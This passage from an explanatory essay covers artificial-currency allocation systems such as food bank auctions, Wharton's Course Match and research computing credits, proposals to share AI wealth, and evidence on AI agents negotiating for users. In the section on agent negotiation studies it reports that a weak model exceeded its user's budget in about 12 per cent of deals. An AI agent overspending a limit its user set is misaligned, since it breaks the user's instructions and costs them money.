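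The weight of food a food bank receives therefore no longer closely follows its need. Under the queue, a food bank with 10 per cent more need got 10 per cent more food. Under the auctions it gets only 4.3 per cent more, and it spends the rest of its larger budget on better food or saves it. The system looks less fair than before if fairness is measured in pounds of food per client, but equally fair if it is measured in budgets, because food banks still receive shares in proportion to their need.

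Prendergast's 2022 paper estimates that moving food to where food banks wanted it more raised its value by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year. Food banks bid in shares, which have no dollar price, but Prendergast's Chicago Booth essay, *Market Forces Can Help Fill Food Banks*, explains how he uses trucking costs to convert them. An extra mile of trucking costs about 80 cents, so if a food bank bids 100 shares less for the same potatoes when they are 500 miles further away, 100 shares are worth about $400 to it.

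In *Choice by Design*, Altmann applied a different method to bids from 2014 to 2017 and estimated that the change did as much good as 32.7 per cent more food. On average, 87.9 per cent of food banks were better off than under the queue, and none was worse off by a statistically significant amount. Only about 36 per cent of the gain came from letting food banks show how much they wanted each load. Another 48 per cent came from offering many loads at once so that food banks could compare them before choosing, and a system without prices might achieve some of that too.

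Food donations also rose by over 100 million pounds around the time of the change. The auctions probably helped, since donors now usually get rid of a load within 12 hours instead of up to three days. Food banks also began to sell each other about 12 million pounds of food a year that they couldn't use. The evidence that the change caused the rest of the increase is mainly the timing, so other causes may have contributed.

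The system was still running in November 2025, when Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) described a morning's bidding at a food bank in Missouri. The food bank badly wanted a truckload of baby formula because a government shutdown had disrupted programmes that supply it. It won some snacks for 3,000 shares but lost the formula to a food bank in New York, which bid 40,000, more than the Missouri food bank had in its account. A food bank with ten times as many clients has about ten times the budget, so it can outbid a smaller one even if each of its clients needs the load less, though in this case New York's families may have needed the formula more.

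The currency is also only as useful as the goods it buys. Discount stores now buy much of the surplus that manufacturers used to donate, and the quality of donations has fallen. Prendergast writes in his essay that some of the wealthier food banks have more or less dropped out and that the system needs some redesign.

### Places on courses

The Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, has about 1,700 students and offers up to 350 courses a semester. It used to auction course places for points. Leftover points were worthless, so students had little reason to save them, and could do better by guessing which courses others would bid for than by bidding what each course was worth to them. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) reports that students were dissatisfied with the auction, and cites earlier research finding that such auctions are neither efficient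 nor fair.

Wharton replaced its bidding system with Course Match, which builds on a method that the economist Eric Budish proposed in 2011. Students now report which schedules they prefer, and the school gives each of them a nearly equal budget of tokens. A computer then searches for course prices at which every student can have the best schedule they can afford without overfilling any course. The second welfare theorem leaves open how traders find equilibrium prices. Course Match finds them, at least approximately, before anyone trades, so nobody loses out by buying early at the wrong price.

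The budgets cannot be exactly equal, because there might then be no prices at which demand equals supply. Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 tokens each, and the course both want most is negotiation, which has one seat left. Every other course is free and has plenty of room. If the negotiation seat costs 100 tokens or less, both will try to buy it, and if it costs more, neither can.

Now suppose Ann has 101 tokens, and a negotiation seat costs 100.5 and a finance seat costs 50. Ann buys the negotiation seat, Ben buys the finance seat, and each adds a free course. Ben envies Ann's schedule, but he wouldn't if it lacked the negotiation seat. If the school had instead let Ann choose her whole schedule first, she would have taken both seats he wanted.

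Budish proved that whenever one student envies another, removing a single course from the envied student's schedule ends the envy. Because the budgets differ, the proof that equal budgets prevent all envy does not apply, but the difference can be tiny, and the school assigns it at random.

Even then, prices may not match students to seats exactly. The mismatch can be measured by squaring the number of seats by which each course is over or under its target and adding up the results, leaving out undersubscribed courses with a price of zero. When students take at most k courses out of M, there are always prices that keep this total to kM/2 or less. With 300 courses and at most eight per student, the limit is 1,200, which would allow every course to miss its target by two seats. The limit doesn't depend on the number of students, so the mismatch matters less in a larger school. But a school cannot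 put 42 people in a room with 40 seats, so Course Match adds two stages that make the schedules fit the available seats.

Course Match also relies on students to describe their preferences correctly. A student choosing five of 300 courses has almost 20 billion possible combinations, though some clash, and she can't rank them all. Suppose she gives high scores to two marketing courses but forgets to report that she wants only one of them because they cover the same material. The computer may buy her both, and the school's records will show her as satisfied because the schedule scores very well on her reported preferences. Budish and colleagues built a reporting system to help students avoid such mistakes.

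Surveys before and after the change found large gains in satisfaction and perceived fairness. The comparisons cannot completely rule out the effects of other differences between the years. They are still important evidence, because measures based on reported preferences would miss the student who had two marketing courses by mistake. *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024) notes that several business schools have since replaced bidding with Budish's method.

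### Time on research computers

ACCESS is a publicly funded American programme that gives researchers time on supercomputers and other machines. Researchers apply for credits and exchange them for time on the machines they choose. They already use some of these credits for AI work, and ACCESS invites machine learning requests in its policies.

Budgets depend on the size of the project. According to ACCESS's *Use credits*, the limits for the three smaller levels are 400,000, 1.5 million and 3 million credits. The largest projects have to request time on particular machines instead. Researchers receive half their credits at the start and the rest after they submit a progress report.

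ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* sets one credit at roughly an hour on one processor core, or a gigabyte of storage. An hour on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most AI work uses, takes more credits because a GPU does more computing. If a machine's owner charged 50 credits per GPU-hour, the first half of a 400,000-credit award would buy 4,000 hours. Rates vary between machines. On Jetstream2, a cloud computing system for researchers, one credit buys one of the system's own units, according to its guide for teachers.

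The machines' operators set these rates themselves. According to ACCESS's *Variable Marketplace RP Documentation*, each machine's normal rate should stay fairly stable, but its operator can offer temporary discounts when too few people are using it. This resembles a market where prices can fall when demand is low but rarely rise when it is high.

If researchers ask for twice as many GPU-hours as a popular machine has, its operator can refuse or reduce their requests. Operators also consider whether the machine suits the work. This may save a researcher from wasting credits on the wrong machine, but somebody has to judge the requests, much as Feeding America's staff once decided who should be offered a truckload.

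One such request came from the Zwicky Transient Facility, an astronomical survey, whose *ACCESS allocation management* gives the text. The astronomers asked for 5,000 GPU-hours on a machine named Expanse to extract features from about 56 million records of how the brightness of objects in the sky changes over time. At around a quarter of a second per record, that comes to roughly 3,900 hours, and they asked for more because some parts of the sky needed extra memory. Researchers can turn unused hours back into credits, so they lose little by overestimating.

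The budgets are less strict than Wharton's. A project that has used about 90 per cent of its computing time can apply to move up to a larger award (Jetstream2, 2025). This is sensible if heavy use is a sign of productive research. But if researchers expect to get more credits when theirs run out, they have less reason to save them, and spending credits on one machine no longer means giving up much time on others.

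ACCESS also assesses projects on merit, with less scrutiny for small awards, rather than trying to give everyone the same budget or poorer universities a larger one. It shows that researchers can manage a budget of computing credits and choose between machines. It is harder to tell whether they get more out of the machines than they would if officials assigned machines directly, because there seems to be no estimate comparable to those for food banks.

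### What a bidder can be sure of getting

Equal tokens might not help someone whose rivals bid more cleverly or work together against her. This was one of the worries about AI agents with equal budgets, and theorists have studied how bad the result could be.

*Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) considers people who repeatedly bid for one resource with an artificial currency. Suppose 100 laboratories share a computer for 10,000 hours, and only one can use it at a time. Each receives 100 tokens, and the highest bidder each hour gets the computer and pays its bid. Each laboratory urgently needs the computer for about 100 hours, scattered at random, and has no use for it otherwise. The benchmark is the most a laboratory could get from its fair share of the time, which here is the use of the computer in all 100 urgent hours.

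The laboratory can simply bid 2 tokens in every urgent hour. If nobody competes, it wins 50 hours and then runs out of tokens. If the others conspire to block it, they must bid slightly more than 2 in every hour, because they can't tell which hours are urgent. Their 9,900 tokens run out about halfway through, and the laboratory gets the 50 or so urgent hours that remain. Either way, it gets about half of its ideal, which was the best guarantee in earlier research.

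Lin and colleagues improve on this by having the laboratory bid a random amount between 0 and about 2.4 tokens in each urgent hour.

- If the others bid 2 in every hour, it beats them in about 17 per cent of its urgent hours until their tokens run out halfway through. That gives it 8 or 9 hours, and it then wins the remaining 50.
- If the others bid only 1, their tokens last almost to the end, but the laboratory beats them in about 59 per cent of its urgent hours.

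It gets about 59 urgent hours in both cases. Lin and colleagues prove that over a long enough period, a bidder can secure 2 − √2, or about 0.59, of her ideal whatever the other bidders do.

No system could guarantee everyone more than about 0.63. In the example, no laboratory has an urgent need in roughly 37 per cent of the hours, while in many others two or more need the computer at once. Even a perfect scheduler who knew every laboratory's needs could therefore serve an urgent request in only about 63 per cent of the 10,000 hours, or 63 hours per laboratory.

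This result is encouraging for equal budgets, because even if Victor's agent is much cleverer than Marta's, hers can follow a simple public strategy and secure most of what she could hope for. But the result assumes that the resource's value to her in one hour is independent of its value in the next. A laboratory whose urgent hours all fall in the week before a conference would not have this guarantee, and neither would Marta if she needed help only on the night before her hearing. The guarantee also depends on her share of the tokens. If she started with a tenth as many tokens, her ideal would be what she could do with a tenth as much time, and she would be sure of only 59 per cent of that.

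### What a whole economy lacks

In each of these systems, the currency has no value outside the system. A food bank with rich supporters cannot buy shares with their donations, and a Wharton student cannot sell her tokens to pay the rent. This keeps differences in wealth out of the market. Ordinary money can't do this, because people use it for everything they buy, and Victor can spend whatever he earns or inherits on AI.

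It also makes the budgets easier to set without changing how people behave. Food banks can't do much about how many poor people live nearby, and students get their tokens just for being enrolled. These budgets are therefore close to lump-sum transfers, unlike a tax on earnings, which discourages work.

A similar problem appears on a small scale when food banks sell surplus food for shares. The committee taxed these sales at 10 per cent because it thought a food bank with food to sell probably had more than enough. Altmann found that the food banks that rely most on the auctions almost never sell, even though storing food is costly for them. Altmann gives the tax and the cost of transport as two of the reasons.

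Each system also has an authority that sets the budgets. A country has a government to do this, but its task is harder because it has to redistribute what people already own. Feeding America created all the shares itself, so nobody had to give any up, and the food banks voted for the new system by a large majority.

Finally, each currency buys only a narrow class of goods, and someone outside the system pays for them. Manufacturers donate the food without receiving any shares, Wharton pays its teachers in dollars, and public money supports the computers. The invented currency is needed only to allocate the goods. In a whole economy, no one outside covers the costs, so the money people spend also has to pay for production. An AI company could accept tokens from Marta for an hour on its best model, but it could not buy chips or electricity with them unless somebody exchanged the tokens for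 money.

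## Should people receive money, AI credits they can sell, or AI credits they cannot sell?

Food banks and business students cannot turn their invented currencies into dollars, but Sam Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of AI that they could sell. On a podcast in 2024, TechSpot reports, he wondered whether "universal basic compute" might replace universal basic income. Everyone would get a slice of the computing power behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. This slice is an example of AI credits, which are computing or model use that people receive as a budget.

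### Sharing AI, or sharing its profits

Moneywise's *Sam Altman wants ‘universal extreme wealth’ for all Americans* reports the figures Altman gave for the idea in a 2025 conversation with the comedian Theo Von. He measured AI output in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. If AI systems produced 20 quintillion tokens a year, 12 quintillion would go to the ordinary market. The world's 8 billion people would share the other 8 quintillion equally, and could use, sell or pool them. Altman preferred this to a basic income because he thought people want a stake in something that grows, and that regular payments would leave them passive. The LessWrong post *On Altman's Interview With Theo Von* agrees that people may well want to help shape the future, but doubts that redistributing compute would let them, even under ideal circumstances.

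The main proposals of 2026 would share money or company stock instead. In April, OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper, introduced in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The paper proposes a public wealth fund and dividends for citizens, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects that will test and challenge such ideas.

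Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill in June that would give the public a half stake in the largest American AI companies. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* describes a one-time tax of 50 per cent, paid in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. The fund would pay dividends and support services such as health care and housing (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)). Its expected size is $7 trillion (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). If it paid out 4 per cent a year, all of it as dividends, each of about 340 million Americans would get roughly $820 a year, compared with the $12,000 a year that the OpenResearch trial paid.

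The press release says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would indeed have paid nothing for the stock, but the dividends could still shrink, so people who relied on them would bear some of the risk.

Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, proposes a "token tax" on AI use and estimates that a 35 per cent rate could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026). The government would use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give each American citizen about $1,760 worth. Suppose Victor spends $400 on AI and Marta $40, and the tax comes out of what they spend. He pays $140 and she pays $14. If they split the proceeds equally, each gets $77 in shares, so Marta comes out $63 ahead. Critics doubt that the government could meter AI use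 accurately. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes another token tax, which would pay for work in construction, child care and elder care, so people would receive jobs rather than budgets.

Anthropic announced in October that it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a "public benefit fund". Its board could add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rose by half from a baseline that Anthropic has not yet disclosed (The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*). Anthropic said in a blog post that it might explore "direct distributions to specific populations" (quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund*, 2026), but it has not said who would receive them or how much they would get. In June it had listed basic income, sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing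 as options for a government facing unprecedented unemployment, according to Fortune (2026).

None of these plans is law. Roll Call thought Sanders's bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, and Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026), a Hungarian news report from mid-October, describes the White House as set on deregulating the industry. In July Quartz (2026) reported that Altman and his colleagues had proposed that each major American AI company give 5 per cent of its equity to a government fund. The plan might require an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether the other companies would agree. Anthropic needs no new law for its fund, but Sultan and Shah note in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the company's stockholders still have to approve it.

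### What a share of the tokens would be worth

Altman told Von that everybody would get a trillion tokens. Moneywise points out that 8 quintillion tokens divided among 8 billion people is only 1 billion each. Giving everyone a trillion would take 400 times as many tokens as his whole example assumed.

A billion tokens is still roughly 7,500 novels' worth of text, but AI agents get through tokens much faster than readers do. The heaviest user at OpenAI uses about 100 billion a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). Over a year, that is as much as 1,200 people would receive under Altman's scheme.

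When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged developers $10 for each million tokens the model wrote and $1.25 for each million it read. At those prices, a billion tokens would cost $10,000 to write or $1,250 to read. But nobody should expect everyone to get $10,000, because AI companies could sell the full 20 quintillion tokens only at a much lower price. At $10 per million, they would cost $200 trillion, which is more than the world's annual economic output.

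Selling the credits would lower the price further. Suppose the market's 12 quintillion tokens sell for $1 per million, and buyers will spend the same $12 trillion whatever the price. At $1 per million, each person's credits seem to be worth $1,000. If people sell half of their credits, the market has 16 quintillion tokens and the price falls to 75 cents. If they sell them all, it falls to 60 cents, and each person gets $600. Buyers gain from the lower price, so the world as a whole does not lose, but the fall is a reason not to value everyone's credits at today's price.

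Somebody also has to pay for the tokens that people receive free. If a million tokens cost 30 cents to produce, companies that sold all 20 quintillion could break even by charging 30 cents per million. If they have to give away 8 quintillion, they need to charge 50 cents per million for the rest. Altman's scheme is therefore a 40 per cent tax on AI output, which companies pay in tokens. Like other taxes, it could discourage production, by making new data centres less profitable.

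The scheme would also leave AI service quite unequal. Say the richest tenth of people buy 70 per cent of the market's 12 quintillion tokens:

- They buy 8.4 quintillion and receive 0.8 quintillion as their equal share.
- Their total is 9.2 quintillion out of 20, or 46 per cent of all AI service.
- That is 11.5 billion tokens for each of them, compared with 1.5 billion for everyone else.

Without the scheme, the richest tenth would have 70 per cent of everything, so equal shares make a real difference. But if everyone else sold them half of their credits, the richest tenth would have 64 per cent. Altman has said that when compute is short it tends to go to the rich, according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*.

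Sales of AI credits would defeat the aim of spreading AI service evenly, but they would not undermine the aim of fair budgets, because the sellers would get money they wanted more than the credits.

### Why sellable credits amount to money

Under the second welfare theorem, it doesn't matter whether the government transfers money or something that people can sell for the same amount. A person's budget is

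money + price of a credit × number of credits + value of everything else she owns

and she can spend all of it on whatever she likes.

When Ann owned 90 per cent of everything, the government moved $40 from her to Ben so that each had $50. It could instead have moved about 61.5 AI hours, which are worth $40 at 65 cents an hour. Ann would then have 28.5 hours and 90 units of food, and Ben would have 71.5 hours and 10 units of food, each worth $50 in total. Ben would sell Ann ten hours for about 19 units of food, leaving her with 38 hours and him with 62, the same as after the money transfer.

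A case for sellable credits therefore needs a reason from outside the theorem. One possible reason is that credits protect people against a rise in the price of AI. Suppose an hour of AI costs $10, and Marta can have either $200 or 20 hours of credits. If the price doubles, the money buys only 10 hours, while the credits still provide 20 and would sell for $400. But if the price halves, the credits are worth only $100, and she may be unable to pay her rent. The theorem assumes complete markets, where she could insure against either change. She can't do that in practice, so the better choice depends on whether she is more worried about AI becoming expensive or about being unable to pay her rent.

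Credits might also help when money cannot buy AI. If a company keeps its prices low during a shortage and turns customers away, a credit that guarantees Marta an hour is worth more to her than the hour's price in dollars. The credit would lose this advantage if the company raised its prices instead.

The remaining reason is political. Bridgewater's Greg Jensen has argued that giving citizens shares directly would give politicians less control over when and how benefits are paid. A legislature can cut next year's cash payment by changing the budget, but it could take back shares only by confiscating them from their owners. This supports giving people some kind of property, though not necessarily AI credits.

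### Reasons to forbid selling

The American economist James Tobin gave the classic account of why a society might treat some goods differently from money in "On Limiting the Domain of Inequality" (1970). He used the term "specific egalitarianism" for the view that people should share certain scarce goods more equally than they share income. Votes are the clearest example. If Victor bought Marta's vote, both would presumably be better off by their own judgement, but an election that allowed this would lose its legitimacy. Tobin also discussed the military draft, which rich men could escape during the American Civil War by paying for a substitute, and wartime rationing of essential goods.

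Tobin thought that rationing made most sense when supply was fixed. If there is only so much sugar, giving people cash to buy it mainly raises its price. If producers can make more, the extra cash leads them to do so, and poor people can decide for themselves what they need. The number of chips limits the supply of AI in the short run, but companies can build more data centres over several years. Tobin's reasoning therefore supports giving people money for AI service in general, and perhaps rationing the scarcest models.

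Some uses of AI are more like voting than like eating sugar, because they affect other people. Suppose ten tenants in Marta's building each receive a credit for one hour of legal help, which is worth $25 to its owner. Each tenant who keeps the credit also makes the landlord more careful to obey the law, which is worth $2 to each of the other nine. The landlord offers $30 per credit. Any tenant who sells gains $5 and costs the other nine $18 in total. If all ten sell, each gains $5 from their own sale and loses $18 from the others' sales, so a ban on selling would leave every tenant $13 better off.

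The ban corrects an externality, which the theorem assumes is absent, so the case for it doesn't depend on tenants being bad judges of their own interests. The landlord might gain more from buying the credits than the tenants lost by selling them, but many people would still object to a court in which he could buy up the other side's help. The same reasoning could apply to AI that helps people answer a tax demand or comment on a planning decision. It doesn't apply to help with garden plans, so it supports credits for particular legal and civic services rather than for AI in general.

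Seb Krier's vouchers, which would help poor people get bargaining agents of their own, have a similar purpose. If Marta sold her voucher, the other agents could reach a deal about the trucks on her street without her. Agents would still be less equal than votes, because Victor can pay for a better one.

### When vouchers can do more than money

A ban on selling can also help a government that cannot tell who needs help. Nora, the abler worker, could choose to earn as little as Joe to collect the grant meant for him. Suppose Joe reads badly, and an AI that reads and writes for him costs $30 a month and is worth $30 to him. Nora reads well, so the same AI would be worth only $10 to her.

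A grant of $30 in money makes posing as Joe $30 more attractive to Nora. A voucher for the AI helps Joe just as much but makes posing as him only $10 more attractive, so the government can help Joe more before Nora starts to pose as him. If people could sell the voucher, she would sell it for $30, and it would be no better than money.

In *Incentive Separability*, Doligalski, Dworczak and two co-authors work out more generally which choices a government should leave alone. Choices among a group of goods are incentive-separable if changing how much of each good people consume, while keeping everyone as well off as before, never changes whether anybody would want to pose as somebody else. Under the paper's conditions, the best policy gives people a budget for these goods and lets them choose freely at undistorted prices.

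If the group includes everything people buy, that budget is money. This is essentially the Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem, under which a good income tax makes taxes and subsidies on particular goods unnecessary. If the group covers only one category, the budget may be a voucher for that category. Doligalski and his co-authors apply this to food vouchers, which people can spend on rice or potatoes but not on shoes.

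The total amount of AI that Joe uses is not incentive-separable, because an hour of it is worth more to him than it would be to Nora if she posed as him. His choice between two companies' reading assistants probably is, since Nora would have no particular reason to prefer either one. The best policy could then be a voucher he can spend with any company at its normal prices. A free subscription to one company's model would be worse, because it would interfere with a choice that has nothing to do with Nora.

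The argument fails if Nora values AI as much as Joe does, because the voucher then tempts her as much as money would. It reverses if abler people value AI more, as when Ines, the part-time programmer, valued it more than Tom, the cleaner. AI vouchers would then attract people like Ines more than people like Tom, so cash would be the better way to help him. The case for vouchers is therefore stronger for a service like reading help, which abler people are unlikely to want, than for general credits.

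### What a ban on selling costs

Suppose the government can give each person either $20 a month or two hours of AI, which cost $10 each. Luis would buy ten hours anyway. The first hour would be worth $8 to Rosa and the second $4. Pavel has no use for AI. The table shows what each kind of help is worth to them.

| | $20 in money | Two hours they can sell | Two hours they cannot sell |
|---|---|---|---|
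| Luis | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Rosa | $20 | $20 | $12 |
| Pavel | $20 | $20 | $0 |

The ban makes no difference to Luis, who uses the free hours and saves $20 of his own money. It affects only people who would rather sell, and by their own judgement it makes them worse off. Of the $60 the government spends on the three, $28 is wasted. Defenders of the ban therefore have to show that it does enough good to other people, as it did for the tenants, or that Rosa and Pavel are mistaken about their own interests.

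Rosa might get round the ban by letting a stranger use her account for $7 an hour. She would make $14, more than the $12 the hours are worth to her, and the stranger would save $6. This black market reduces the waste, but it defeats the purpose of the ban and rewards people who break the rules.

Preventing such sales would be harder for AI than for many other goods. The company could check Rosa's identity each time she logs in, but the stranger could send her his questions. To find out whom the answers were for, the company might have to read her conversations. There is also no clear line between selling credits and working. If Rosa uses her hours to produce translations and a shop pays her for them, most people would be pleased for her, but the shop has in effect bought some of her AI. Allowing donations, as Altman suggested in 2024, would make sales even harder to prevent, because a recipient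 could pay the donor privately.

The objection to banning sales is that it is paternalistic, since Marta may be right to want a winter coat more than help with her hearing. This objection is weaker when someone sells under pressure, for example if a lender demands a year's credits in advance as security for a small loan. But a law could ban the sale of credits people have not yet received and still let them sell this month's.

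As a compromise, the government could buy back unused credits at half price. Rosa would use her first hour and return the second, which would bring her total to $13. Pavel would return both and get $10. The three returned hours could go to other people, and no landlord could buy them up. But Nora could return credits too, so she would regain some of her incentive to pose as Joe.

### One country or everyone?

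Altman's token scheme covers all 8 billion people, while most of the later proposals cover Americans. If the 8 quintillion tokens went only to Americans, each would get about 23.5 billion instead of 1 billion.

Even within one country, it can be unclear who would be paid. Roll Call describes the dividends in Sanders's bill as payments to taxpayers, while Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* describes annual payments to Americans. If only taxpayers qualify, people too poor to file a tax return might get nothing.

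The argument for the bill seems to apply to more people than the bill would pay. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders reasons that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and so "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity". A Kenyan novelist whose books helped to train a model has as good a claim on these grounds as an American novelist, but she would receive no dividend. Congress can reply that it answers to American voters and taxes companies within its reach.

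Sharing the dividend more widely would make each payment small but could do much more good. Spread over the whole world, the $820 dividend would come to about $35 a person. With the logarithmic utilities of Ann and Ben, $820 split among 23 people who each live on $1,000 a year would do about 40 times as much good as $820 given to one American who lives on $40,000.

The people who could gain most from money may gain least from AI credits they cannot sell. A farmer without a phone or reliable electricity can do nothing with a billion tokens except sell them. A tool that gives her crop advice by voice might be worth more than its cost if somebody also supplied the phone, but otherwise she would be better off with the cash. *Why UBI won't save us from AI* reports on an event where people who run large cash-transfer programmes and researchers who study AI's effects on society discussed "predistribution",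 which means giving people AI tools and capital. It warns that the two fields often talk past each other.

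## Would fair budgets stay fair once people use AI to earn and bargain?

A farmer whose AI helps her grow more maize will have more to spend next year, and so will a shopkeeper whose AI gets better prices from suppliers. If some people gain much more than others, budgets that were fair at the start may not be fair ten years later. The second welfare theorem doesn't deal with this problem, because in it the government redistributes only once.

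### One transfer or many

In the theorem, the government makes its transfers before anyone trades, and people then trade for all future dates at once. On the same morning, Ann can sell the work she will do in 2040 and buy the AI hours she will want in 2045. Her budget includes everything she will ever earn, valued at that morning's prices, so the government has nothing to correct later.

Real people go on trading, and few of them can sell their future earnings in advance. A child born in 2040 cannot trade in a market that closed in 2026, so she starts with whatever her parents and the government give her. Even if every adult had the same budget in 2026, some would save and others wouldn't, and their children would start out unequal unless the government made another transfer.

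People come to expect such transfers. Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 each and know that the government will divide their wealth equally in ten years. Ben plans to spend everything. Ann could save $40, which would grow to $60, but she would keep only $30 after the division, so she may as well spend it now. If a thousand people shared her savings, she would keep 6 cents. An expected transfer that depends on wealth is therefore a tax on saving, and complete equalisation among many people is a tax of nearly 100 per cent.

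If everyone gets the same grant at eighteen, nobody can qualify for more by saving less. But the taxes that fund the grants may still discourage saving or work.

### Why AI makes this harder

A winter coat keeps Marta warm but does little for her income. People want AI agents largely for what the agents can get them in other markets. Shahidi and colleagues call this derived demand, and give the example of an agent that compiles price lists for gas grills, which nobody enjoys watching for its own sake. Like training courses and tools, AI can raise people's later budgets. But an agent can also bargain against other people, and a better price for its user is then a worse price for someone else. The theorem doesn't account for this bargaining, because in a competitive equilibrium everybody faces the same prices and has nothing to bargain over.

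*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which access to agents can differ. Some people have no agent. Some agents reason better, work faster, make fewer mistakes or can use more databases and tools than others. And a large company may run thousands of agents where a household runs one. These differences can reinforce each other, since a thousand good agents can do things that neither one good agent nor a thousand bad ones could. Two people with identical agents may also get different results if one is better at giving instructions.

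Sharp and colleagues think agents could also narrow existing gaps. Rich people already have accountants and lawyers, so an agent that fills in forms and claims benefits may help Marta more than Victor. Which effect is larger will depend partly on how much a better agent is worth in a negotiation.

### What a stronger agent gains

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. To measure what a weak agent costs its user, they used negotiations between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, as the baseline. Weaker models paid 1 to 2 per cent more when they replaced the buyer and received 7 to 14 per cent less when they replaced the seller.

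Some weak agents also ignored their instructions. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed to pay more than its user's budget in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with under 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. A government can hardly make budgets fair if people's agents overspend them. However, agents with small budgets bargained harder, which favours poorer users, while agents with plenty to spend tended to accept the first price they could afford.

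These were simulations with models that are now out of date, and the results affected no one. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real people and real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received a budget of $100. An AI interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded for a week without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

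Everyone started with the same money, so the experiment comes close to testing equal budgets with unequal agents. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20. In one case Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. The average participant bought 2.7 items and sold 2.7 in the real market, so at these rates Opus would be worth about $14 more to its user than Haiku, on a budget of $100. (The estimate may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.)

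The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Before the survey, Anthropic showed them their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, but this difference could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the survey could also have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices, so people with Haiku could not make up for having the weaker agent by giving it tougher instructions.

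When both sides have Opus, the seller's $2.68 advantage and the buyer's $2.45 advantage nearly cancel out. Each side has a reason to pay for a stronger agent, even though neither would gain much on price if both did. They would still get something for their money, because Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found similarly mixed results in 9,840 simulated negotiations between a buyer and a supplier. Leaving aside losses from delay, the strongest models achieved 98.9 per cent of the possible joint gain and the weakest 91.0 per cent. Among models from the same company, the stronger one usually took more of the gain. For example, GPT-5.2 got 37.9 per cent as a buyer, while the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent from the same seller. Between companies, a model's strength was a poor predictor of its share. Alibaba's best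 Qwen model kept only 27 per cent as a seller against other companies' best models.

The patience assigned to the agents mattered far more, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation in the split that Liang and Xu could explain. Telling an agent to act as if its user can wait costs nothing. Marta's agent could do this even if she needed the deal by Friday. But in the study both sides knew each other's patience, and a real landlord might not believe her agent. So richer people may be able to buy better deals, but not as reliably as Project Deal alone suggests.

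### How equal budgets diverge

Small advantages matter more when people reinvest what they earn. Leila and Sam each start with $10,000. Leila spends hers on AI for her online shop, earns 10 per cent a year and reinvests it all. The table compares her with two versions of Sam.

| | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Leila earns 10% and reinvests all of it | $25,900 | $174,500 |
| Sam earns 10% and spends half of it | $16,300 | $43,200 |
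| Sam earns 4% and reinvests all of it | $14,800 | $32,400 |

In the second row, Leila ends up four times as rich as Sam, even though their budgets were equal. Sam could have copied her but chose to spend more along the way. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, his spending and remaining wealth are together worth $10,000 at the start, the same as Leila's fortune.

In the third row, Sam saves the same fraction of his income as Leila but still falls behind, because he can't get the return she does. He might be a carer whose work AI does little to speed up. With complete markets, this wouldn't matter, because he could buy a share in Leila's shop and earn the same return. In practice, he may not know her, and she may not want a partner.

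Fixed costs can have the same effect. If an AI agent costs $900 a year and raises the return on any sum from 4 to 10 per cent, it isn't worth buying for someone with $10,000, who would gain only $600 a year. Someone with $100,000 would earn 9.1 per cent after paying for it. So once luck has made one person richer, she can earn a higher return from then on.

### If capital earns most of the income

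In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel describe this process for a whole economy and call for a steeply progressive tax on capital. Capital is everything besides people's work that helps to produce goods, such as machines and buildings. Its owners have historically received 20 to 40 per cent of income in rich countries. When they built more machines, each extra machine earned less because there were too few workers to run it, and wages rose. Trammell and Patel think that once robots can run the machines, this will stop and capital's share of income will approach 100 per cent.

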